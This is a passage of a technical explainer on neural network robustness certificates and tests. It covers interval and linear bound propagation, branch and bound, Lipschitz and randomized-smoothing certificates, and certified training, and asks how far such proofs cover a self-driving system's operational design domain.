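# Robustness certificates and testing for neural networks: what each guarantees outside the training data

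## What a certificate, a test and an operational design domain are

Robustness certificates and tests both provide evidence that a neural network will behave acceptably on inputs absent from its training data. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that one particular network's output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set, usually a small neighbourhood of one data point. A test runs the network on chosen inputs and records the outputs. Engineers need such evidence most when a network must work across a wide range of conditions, as in a self-driving car that operates day and night on dry and wet roads. They call the stated range of conditions the operational design domain (ODD).

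### Networks, specifications and local robustness

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset as an example. Each picture has 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The output is a list of ten scores, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score. A steering network takes in a camera's pixels and returns a single number, the steering command.

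The network has layers of neurons between its input and output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples. The weights then stay fixed, and the network has a definite output for every possible list of 784 numbers, including the great majority that don't look like digits.

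One can prove that some programs are fully correct, such as a routine for computing factorials, because there is a mathematical definition to check them against. Albarghouthi points out that this is impossible for a network that recognises cats, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat picture. Verification therefore checks narrower properties. A specification states one such property as a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs.

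Local robustness is the most studied property. For an image c, the precondition admits every image whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most some amount ε, say 0.1, and the postcondition requires the network to give all of these images the same label as c. These images form the perturbation set, which is far too large to test exhaustively. Even with only the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file, a perturbation set of radius 0.1 around an MNIST digit holds more than 10^1,100 images. When the network outputs a number instead of a label, the postcondition allows a tolerance. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, justified a tolerance by noting that two attempts to mark the centre of a lane in the same 1,280-pixel-wide image commonly differed by 10 pixels.

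A precondition doesn't have to mention a data point. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions by choosing the action with the lowest score. If the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and one's own is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. Writing that specification required knowledge of aircraft, and Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think that finding the right specification is harder than proving that a network meets it.

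### Verifiers, certificates and tests

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specified property and tries to determine whether the property holds. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, lists three possible answers: "holds", "violated" and "unknown". A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the answer is "holds". It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and answers "violated" only when the property is violated. Given enough time, a sound and complete verifier either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a complete verifier slightly differently, as one that confirms every true property.

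Safety depends on soundness, but soundness alone does not make a verifier useful. A program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. Useful verifiers are sound and often answer "holds". Many of them are incomplete, because complete verification takes too long on large networks. When an incomplete verifier answers "unknown", the engineer learns nothing about whether the property holds.

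A certificate is a proof produced by a sound verifier or an equivalent computation. It is unrelated to the certificates that aviation regulators issue. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) use the word for the radius itself, the distance from an input within which the label provably cannot change. They also stress that the proof establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently classifies a 7 as a 1, a certificate at that image guarantees that the network will classify every image within the radius as a 1. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly within a given radius.

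A network without a certificate may still be robust. Brau and colleagues treat robustness and the ability to prove it as logically independent. Some networks are hard to fool, but proving their robustness is impractical. A simple linear classifier allows an exact proof at every input, but the certified radii may still be tiny.

A test needs only an input and a criterion for an acceptable output, which can be the same postcondition that a verifier would use. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026), which verifies small steering networks trained in a driving simulator, contrasts a test, which shows what happened on the inputs that someone ran, with formal verification, which computes a guarantee for a whole set of inputs, including those that nobody has run.

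How the tester picks the inputs matters as much as how many there are. In adversarial testing, an optimiser searches for inputs on which the network fails. Statistical testing draws inputs at random from the mix expected in use, and coverage-guided testing looks for inputs that exercise something earlier tests did not. A thousand passes on randomly drawn inputs are evidence about the failure rate, but the same number on sunny images an engineer picked by hand shows little about any other inputs.

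### The operational design domain

The idea of an ODD comes from the car industry. ISO (2023), the international standards body, defines it in its standard ISO 34503 as the specific conditions within which an automated driving system "is designed to function". The standard applies mainly to level 3 and level 4 systems, which do the driving themselves but only under limited conditions. A level 5 system would have an unlimited ODD. Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023) summarises the standard's three categories as scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Under its headings, the ODD of a motorway driving system might look like this (the values are made up for illustration):

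- Drivable area: motorways with separated carriageways, visible lane markings and a paved surface
- Junctions: no roundabouts, no intersections
- Temporary structures: no roadworks
- Rainfall and snowfall: rain up to 5 mm per hour, no snow
- Particulates: no fog, smoke or dust
- Illumination: daylight, or night with street lighting
- Traffic agents: cars, lorries and motorcycles, but no pedestrians or cyclists
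- Subject vehicle: speeds up to 100 km/h

Such a list specifies the system. ISO uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the place where the system is deployed. According to the standard, an ODD definition will in all practical cases miss some attributes or occurrences of the real place, so the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD. The standard does not cover basic procedures for testing the attributes or requirements for monitoring them on the road.

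Aviation has also adopted the concept. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a machine-learning component for take-off. Its ODD has two parameters: airspeed from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitude from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the designers either meant to exclude them or missed a requirement and should have set the limit at something like Mach 0.5. Because there are too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on, the designers restrict the learned model's ODD to altitudes of 0 feet and above, and the rest of the component has to handle lower altitudes.

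An ODD is a region in a space with one axis per parameter, so an ODD with two parameters can be drawn as an area on a two-dimensional graph. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) report in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that most formal treatments represent it this way. They add that the range of a single parameter can be obvious, but how parameters constrain one another is almost impossible to specify in advance if it depends on something like the weather. To that extent, every ODD description is an approximation.

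An ODD is also defined by different variables from a perturbation set, which causes trouble for camera systems in particular. The ODD uses speed, rainfall, light and so on, while the perturbation set uses pixel values. One point in the ODD (dusk, light rain, 60 km/h) corresponds to an enormous number of images, depending on details such as the colour of the car ahead and the shape of every puddle, and nobody has a formula that lists them.

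### Three senses of "outside the training data"

People use the phrase "outside the training data" for three quite different situations.

An input can be absent from the training set but close to an example in it. For instance, adding a little sensor noise to a training photograph produces a new input whose pixel values each differ only slightly from the original's.

An input may also be distant from every training point and still inside the ODD. Suppose the motorway system above learned only from dry daylight images. A wet road at night, with spray from a lorry, is within its ODD, so the system is supposed to handle it. Distance here means distance between pixel values, the measure that local robustness uses, so a night-time image of a road counts as distant even if the training set contains the same road in daylight. The cutoff between nearby and distant is the radius ε of the claim under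 discussion, so it varies from claim to claim.

Finally, an input may lie outside the ODD, as a snow-covered motorway does here. The system should then usually detect this and hand over control or stop, and the network is no longer required to give a correct output.

Kaakai and colleagues use a similar scheme with one fewer category. They distinguish between the data used in learning, "out-of-sample" data inside the ODD, on which one can reasonably expect the model to generalise, and data outside the ODD, which the model should not process. The out-of-sample category includes inputs both near to and far from the training data. Grouping these together may suit a discussion of requirements, but it obscures the distinction that matters for certificates. Cheng noted in 2019 that certified training yields proofs only at the training points and leaves distant inputs in the ODD uncovered.

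The ODD's boundary can itself be wrong. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that fall inside an ODD as written but would fall outside it if its description had included one more parameter. For example, the motorway list doesn't include dirt on the lens, so an image taken through a mud-spattered lens counts as an ordinary input from inside the ODD.

### Three forms of claim, and what refutes each

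A certificate supports a claim of the form "for every input in this set, the output is acceptable." A single counterexample refutes the claim, where a counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but produces an output that violates the postcondition. A bug in the verifier leaves the claim unproved but does not make it false.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the annual competition for neural network verifiers, including what counts as a counterexample. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and in general nobody knows the true answer beforehand. If one tool returns "holds" and another returns "violated", the second must prove its answer by supplying the input it found, so that the organisers can run it. A correct answer earns 10 points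 and a wrong one loses 150.

Earlier editions let a counterexample miss the constraints by a small numerical tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026 the input has had to satisfy the precondition exactly. The output computed for an input still depends slightly on how the computer rounds numbers. If the output breaks the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers do not count the result against a tool that claimed a proof.

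A successful adversarial test supports the claim that a particular input makes the network fail. One can refute this claim by running the input and getting an acceptable output, or by showing that the input was outside the allowed set or that the tester mislabeled it. Successes on other inputs, however many, have no bearing on it. An unsuccessful search does not establish that every input is safe.

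"Failures have probability at most p under this mix of inputs" is a statistical claim. The mix is the operational profile, the probability with which each kind of input occurs in use. One failure does not refute such a claim unless p is zero. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand independent draws can be as high as 63 per cent. Ten failures in those draws would be strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of that many is at most about one in ten million if the claim is true. A change in the mix does not refute the claim either. If the cars move from Arizona to Norway, the claim about Arizona remains as true as it was, but it does not bound the probability of failure in Norway.

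These forms can combine, which often causes confusion. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that a randomly drawn input is both correctly classified and robust. The claim about each input is universal and comes with a proof, but the claim about the population is statistical, and researchers estimate it from a finite test set. A certified accuracy of 60 per cent therefore combines proofs about individual images with a statistical estimate. Researchers can also prove a proportion directly. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) defines a property that holds when at least a given share of an input region, measured by volume, leads to acceptable outputs. Measuring by volume assumes that every input in the region is equally likely, which is seldom true of conditions on a road.

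### A network with two neurons

A very small network makes it possible to check all of this by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the specification requires f to be above 0 everywhere in that square. *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains that most properties in the literature similarly reduce to proving that a single output never drops below 0 on a given set. For instance, "the score for 7 beats the score for 1" becomes a condition on the difference between the two scores.

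Suppose the square is the ODD and the training data consist of the single point (0.5, 0.1). At this point the first neuron outputs ReLU(0.4) = 0.4 and the second outputs ReLU(0.6) = 0.6, so f = 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3, which comfortably meets the requirement. At the nearby point (0.52, 0.12), f is 0.26. At (0.2, 0.9), which is far from the training point but still inside the ODD, the first neuron outputs ReLU(−0.7) = 0 and the second outputs ReLU(1.1) = 1.1, so f is −0.6. The point (1.4, 0.1) is outside the ODD, so the specification does not apply to it.

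So the requirement is false, and any method that reassures an engineer about this network has missed something. The example is easier than a camera system in one respect, because the axes of its ODD are also the network's inputs.

What can each kind of evidence, from a proof around one data point to years of driving records, establish about distant inputs inside the operational design domain and about inputs outside it?

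## Proofs around single data points: how they are computed and what they achieve

One can try the main methods for proving local robustness by hand on the two-neuron network introduced earlier:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5

The requirement is still that f stay above 0. At the training point (0.5, 0.1), f is 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation set around this point is the square where x₁ runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0 to 0.2. A verifier computes bounds on f that hold throughout that square.

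### Interval bounds

The simplest way to find such limits is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network one operation at a time. The two neurons are a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, and largest when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output a − b + 0.5 is therefore at least 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7.

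The interval [−0.1, 0.7] contains negative numbers, so the verifier returns "unknown". The calculation is sound, because f does stay inside the interval, but the interval is too wide to be useful. f would reach −0.1 only if a were 0.2 and b were 0.8 at the same input, but a is 0.2 only at x₁ = 0.4 and b is 0.8 only at x₁ = 0.6. Replacing each neuron with a separate range ignores that both depend on the same x₁.

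The arithmetic is the same in a larger network. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints m and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and constants c, then the new midpoints are Wm + c and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Computing the ranges for a whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice. But each layer loses more information about how the neurons' values depend on each other, and in a deep network with ordinary training the final ranges are usually far too wide to prove anything.

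### Linear bounds

Carrying expressions through the layers instead of ranges avoids the loss. Everywhere in the square, a equals x₁ − x₂ and b equals x₁ + x₂, so x₁ cancels in the difference and a − b = −2x₂. Then f = 0.5 − 2x₂, and since x₂ lies between 0 and 0.2, f lies between 0.1 and 0.5. These bounds are exact, and they prove the property.

CROWN is the best-known linear bound propagation method. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, replaces each neuron with an expression in terms of the layer before, and continues until only the inputs remain. It substitutes the input ranges at the end, after terms have cancelled where possible.

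The difficulty comes when a ReLU may switch between passing its input on and returning 0. Move the square so that its centre is (0.25, 0.1), with x₁ between 0.15 and 0.35 and x₂ between 0 and 0.2. Now x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.05 to 0.35. In one part of the square a equals x₁ − x₂ and in the rest it equals 0, so no single linear expression is correct throughout. CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines instead. If its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

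αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through its corner.

Replacing a with the lower line gives the lower bound f ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.5. If α = 0, the bound falls to −0.05 at x₁ = 0.35, x₂ = 0.2, which is too low to prove the property. If α = 1, it simplifies to 0.5 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1 and proves the property. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the best one. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, adjusting the slopes of all such neurons together. It is one component of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that came first in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on.

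### Branch and bound

Sometimes no choice of slopes can prove a requirement that holds. Suppose the specification also forbids f from exceeding 0.51 on the same square around (0.25, 0.1). Bounding f from above requires the upper line for a, which is 0.875(x₁ − x₂) + 0.04375. Substituting it gives f ≤ 0.54375 − 0.125x₁ − 1.875x₂, and the right-hand side reaches 0.525 at x₁ = 0.15, x₂ = 0. The true maximum of f is 0.5, so the requirement holds, but this bound doesn't prove it, and the upper line has no slope to adjust.

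Treating the neuron's two states as separate cases solves this problem. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, a is exactly x₁ − x₂, so f = 0.5 − 2x₂, which is at most 0.5. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, a is 0, so f = 0.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.35. In both cases f does not exceed 0.51, which completes the proof.

In branch and bound, the verifier computes a bound, splits a neuron into its two states if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats this on any case that remains open. The method can be complete because once the verifier has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is linear in each case and nothing is left to approximate. It can also be very slow, since k neurons that may switch give up to 2ᵏ cases. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on all of them. In practice, good bounds settle most cases long before the verifier has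 split every neuron.

The bound of 0.35 did not use the condition x₁ ≤ x₂ that defines its case. In that case x₂ − x₁ is never negative, so adding β(x₂ − x₁) with any β ≥ 0 cannot lower the right-hand side, and the result is still an upper bound on f. With β = 1 it becomes 0.5 − 2x₁, which is at most 0.2, the true maximum in this case. α,β-CROWN uses β in this way to include the conditions from earlier splits in the same linear calculation, which takes little compute and runs well on graphics processors.

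A verifier can also split input ranges. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the competition have only five inputs, so splitting their ranges is feasible. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

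The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much these techniques add to plain linear bounds. One of its organisers entered a minimal tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, with no branching. On the 3,373 problems in the regular track, SuperSimple reported 544 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 1,982. The gap in counterexamples was much smaller, at 1,007 against 1,182. Branching accounts for only part of the difference in proofs, since SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. Some benchmarks also favoured α,β-CROWN because their creators had filtered out problems that CROWN could solve alone.

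### Lipschitz bounds

Interval and linear bounds cover one perturbation set at a time. An alternative is to compute a single bound on how fast the output can change across all inputs. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L·d. If f is 0.3 at some point and L is 2, the input has to move by at least 0.3/2 = 0.15 before f can reach 0. In general, the certified radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz bound.

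The squares above use the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change in any one number. Lipschitz certificates mostly use the ℓ2 distance instead, which is the ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

For the two-neuron network, we can bound L by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. A layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, since a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. The first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂), which makes every vector longer by a factor of √2. Taking the difference a − b stretches by at most another √2, so L ≤ 2 and the certified radius at (0.5, 0.1) is 0.3/2 = 0.15. No larger radius would be valid, because f reaches 0 at (0.5, 0.25), which is 0.15 away.

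That result depends largely on the first layer stretching all directions equally. Layers in ordinary networks stretch some directions much more than others. Multiplying their constants amounts to assuming that each layer's most-stretched direction feeds into the next layer's. The product is often enormous, and dividing the margin by it then gives a valid but tiny certificate.

Researchers therefore build networks whose Lipschitz constant is small by design. They usually use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks from such matrices with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems had at most 32 million. Their training algorithm keeps each matrix orthogonal as it is updated, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network stays at 1. Image networks also have to combine information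 from neighbouring positions, normally with convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, the only convolutions that preserve all distances are shifts of the image, possibly with the sign reversed. They therefore used shifts, which need no parameters.

When there are several classes, the margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Both scores can move when the input moves, so the formula needs an extra factor, and the theorem that Brau and colleagues give for ℓ2 is

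certified radius = margin / (√2·L).

Computing the radius takes one ordinary run of the network. It needs no search or time limit, so a vehicle could in principle compute a radius for every camera frame as it arrives.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing doesn't look inside the network. It takes any classifier, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and asks which label comes out most often. The rule "return the most frequent label" defines a new classifier, the smoothed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far one can move the input before that rule can give a different answer. With two classes, if the winning label has probability p under the noise, the ℓ2 radius is

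R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. With more classes, R is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the winner and the runner-up.

The formula can be derived from the case of a flat decision boundary. If the original classifier changes its answer across a flat boundary at distance D from the image, the noisy image stays on the original side with probability Φ(D/σ). Setting this equal to p gives D = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Moving the image by D toward the boundary puts it on the boundary, where the votes split evenly. Cohen and colleagues showed that this is the worst case, so for the same p, no other boundary shape allows a smaller move to change the winner.

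Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so one estimates it by running the network on many noisy copies and then uses a cautious lower limit. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the limit rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.91, but this takes a hundred times as much computation. The certificate holds only with a stated confidence, so it is not a proof like a linear bound. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the procedure may issue up to about one false certificate per thousand images on average.

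The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network's prediction may change after a much smaller change to the input. If an engineer certifies the smoothed version but installs the original because it needs one run per frame instead of thousands, the installed system has no certificate. Brau and colleagues consider the computation the method needs at run time and its probabilistic guarantee strong obstacles to using it.

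### Certified training

All of these methods give poor results on networks that were not trained for certification. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Certified training includes the bound in this loss.

This differs from adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm looks for a harmful perturbation of each example and the network learns from the result. An attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the loss it produces is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that minimising a lower bound is risky because the optimiser tends to move towards networks where the bound is inaccurate, on which the attack fails but a better attack would succeed. When training minimises an upper bound instead, a looser bound gives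 a higher loss, so the optimiser avoids looseness.

Their method applies to networks with one hidden layer. It rests on the inequality

gap after any perturbation ≤ gap before + ε·S

where the gap is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, and S is a limit, computed from the weights alone, on how steeply the gap can change. Adding S to the loss for every pair of labels pushes the network towards gentle slopes. An exact S is too hard to compute, so they relaxed the problem to one with an efficient solution. Any intermediate value in their calculation is already a valid upper bound, which means that a certificate is available throughout training without extra work. On MNIST the resulting network misclassified 4.2 per cent of unperturbed test images, and they proved that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35 per cent. Exact methods at the time could take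 hours for a single example, even on networks with a few hundred neurons.

Later work on deeper networks relies heavily on interval bounds, despite their poor results above. The training loss uses the lowest score that interval arithmetic allows for the right label and the highest score it allows for each wrong label. These bounds are fast enough to compute at every training step, and training on them changes the network until the intervals become informative. For example, near (0.5, 0.1) the two-neuron network computes 0.5 − 2x₂ by subtracting two neurons that both depend on x₁. If training set the weights of a to zero and changed b to ReLU(2x₂), the network would compute the same values there, but interval arithmetic would now give [0.1, 0.5] and prove the property.

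Not every useful function has such a convenient form, so the network loses some accuracy on ordinary images. Recent methods try to reduce this drop in accuracy. MTL-IBP, for instance, uses a weighted average of the loss under attack and the loss from interval bounds, and the weight controls the tradeoff between accuracy and ease of proof.

Lipschitz networks also need a special loss. A network with L = 1 always has a certificate, but the certified radius is too small to be useful if the margins are close to zero. One loss that Brau and colleagues describe penalises any training image whose margin is smaller than √2·L·ε, the margin needed to certify a radius of ε.

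### What the best networks achieve

Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of six image classifiers that its proposer trained with MTL-IBP and considers state of the art. CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The radii are ℓ∞ distances, so ε = 2/255 allows every colour value to change by up to 2 of its 255 steps. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers. The proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

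| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

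Raising the radius from 2 steps to 8 lowers standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 26 points, even though a change of 8 steps is still hard for a person to notice. At 8 steps, the ordinary CNN-7 classifies 57.19 per cent of the images correctly, and the verifier proves robustness for 35.49 per cent. Timeouts can explain at most 1.34 points of the gap, so most of the other images in it probably have real counterexamples.

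Timeouts matter more at 2/255. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out, and almost half of those came from the wide CNN-7 at this radius, where proofs are harder to complete than on the narrower network. The wide network's certified accuracy is nearly six points lower, but this doesn't show that it is less robust. If every image whose query timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the narrow one 72.6 per cent.

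Reported accuracies are higher for Lipschitz networks. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 73.2 per cent and a standard accuracy of 85.0 per cent. A larger network trained with extra generated images reaches 81.7 per cent certified and 92.7 per cent standard accuracy. But these certificates cover an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which contains a very different set of images from an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The ℓ2 radius allows a change of 36 steps in a single colour value, or of about 0.65 of a step in each of the 3,072 values. The ℓ∞ radius allows every value to change by 2 steps, and the corners of that set lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 111/255.

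A fair comparison would therefore need an ℓ2 certificate of radius 111/255, which covers the whole ℓ∞ set. The nearest radius Hu and colleagues report is 108/255, where their best certified accuracy is 55.8 per cent, about ten points below the 66.04 per cent in the table. This gap shows that a radius means little unless its norm is also given. It is not a criticism of their method, because they didn't train their networks for the ℓ∞ set.

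On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, their two-billion-parameter networks reach a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 22.4 per cent at a radius of 1. The standard accuracies of these two networks are 57.0 and 41.0 per cent respectively. Work on randomized smoothing commonly uses the larger radius. A change of that size can move one colour value all the way from 0 to 1 or, if spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, move each value by about two-thirds of a step of 1/255.

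Size helped on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, where Hu and colleagues kept the depth at 32 layers and made the network four times as wide. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10 without the generated images, the wider of their two networks did better at radius 36/255 (73.2 against 71.2 per cent) but worse at 108/255 (43.3 against 45.9 per cent). They attribute a decline of this kind to overfitting on a small dataset.

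### Differences between training runs

Published results usually describe a single trained network. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Changing the seed barely affects accuracy, but Le and Cao (2026) found in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that it can have a very large effect on certified accuracy.

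One experiment used ten small networks trained on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. Training stopped for each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4 per cent. α,β-CROWN then ran on the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per image. Across the ten networks, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the verifier proved robustness for 54.3 per cent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The best and worst seeds were 83 points apart.

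Le and Cao repeated the experiment with a network that has to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius, while accuracy varied by 0.198 points. They compared these numbers with the improvements claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, including the 8 points that Hu and colleagues report on ImageNet. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. They conclude that many of the claimed advances are no larger than the differences between seeds.

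The MNIST figure should cause less alarm because it was measured at a radius of 0.007, where the share of proved images falls most steeply. The average share fell from 81.6 per cent at 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008, so seeds whose typical radius differs by only about 15 per cent would produce a spread of nearly 30 points at 0.007. Le and Cao also used ordinary training, with no bound in the loss, whereas the papers they criticise are about methods for raising certified robustness. Their experiment therefore can't show whether networks from certified training vary as much between seeds. The complaint about missing confidence intervals holds either way, and repeating the training with several seeds would answer it.

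Le and Cao object to training many networks and keeping the one with the most certificates, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test data. They split their 100 images into two halves and checked whether the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.311 on the Mars images, so a seed's high score there was partly luck with the particular images. A certificate for one network at one image holds however the engineer chose that network, but only for those exact weights. If the manufacturer retrains the network on new data, or on the same data with another seed, every certificate has to be computed again, and the new total may be quite different even when the accuracy is the same.

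## Why proofs around data points do not cover an operational design domain

Even with a certificate for every training image, the motorway system described earlier would still have to drive on wet roads at night, which none of those images show. The certificates would not prove how the network behaves on inputs far from those images, or that the output it keeps near each image is correct. Nor would they prove that the pixel changes they cover include those produced by fog or a moving camera.

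### Cheng's theorem and its premise

Cheng trained networks to find the centre of the lane ahead, using TuSimple, a public collection of road images with marked lanes. Cheng cropped most of the sky out of each image, then shrank the image to 320 × 128 greyscale pixels. The label was the midpoint between the left and right lane markings at a fixed height in the image.

The training method has two settings, an output tolerance Δ and a limit κ on how far each of the network's features can move. Features are the numbers that the earlier layers extract from an image and pass to the last layers. Cheng uses interval arithmetic to find the range that the output cannot leave when each feature moves by up to κ. If the whole range lies within Δ of the label, the image adds nothing to the loss. Otherwise, the loss grows with the part of the range outside that tolerance. One experiment used Δ = 10 pixels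 and κ = 0.01.

If the loss over the training set is zero, the theorem guarantees that any input whose features all lie within κ of some training image's features gets an output within Δ of that image's label. Distorting a whole image can alter every pixel, and change many pixels by a large amount, but may change the features only slightly. The set of inputs covered by the theorem can therefore include distortions that a pixel-wise set excludes. The intervals also pass through only the last few layers, so they stay narrower than if they started at the pixels.

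The premise usually fails for distant inputs. An image of a wet road at night need not have features within 0.01 of those of a dry daylight image in every coordinate, and if it doesn't, the theorem does not apply to it.

Even when the premise holds, the proof only bounds how far the output is from the training image's label. Suppose a night image has its lane centre at pixel 500, but its features lie within κ of those of a daylight training image labelled 640. The output is then guaranteed to be between 630 and 650, at least 130 pixels from the correct value. Training with this loss does not rule this out for images outside the training set.

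Cheng also remarks that in practice the loss never reaches zero. The loss is an average of terms that are never negative, so the guarantee still holds around each image whose own term is zero. But the paper doesn't count those images.

Cheng started with 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds, kept the best six, and trained each for ten more passes through the data with the robust loss. Average performance stayed about the same. To test robustness, Cheng used an attack that changes the pixel values in one step, in the direction that most increases the error, and measured the smallest step that moved an originally perfect prediction by 80 pixels. For models 1 and 6, a large share of the images needed a bigger step after robust training, while model 2 hardly improved.

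These results are weak evidence even for nearby inputs. Cheng compared each network before and after the ten extra passes, so additional training alone may explain part of the gain. A one-step attack also tests only one direction, so it can miss smaller harmful changes. All the images came from TuSimple, so the experiment provides no evidence about conditions missing from that dataset.

### The gap on the two-neuron network

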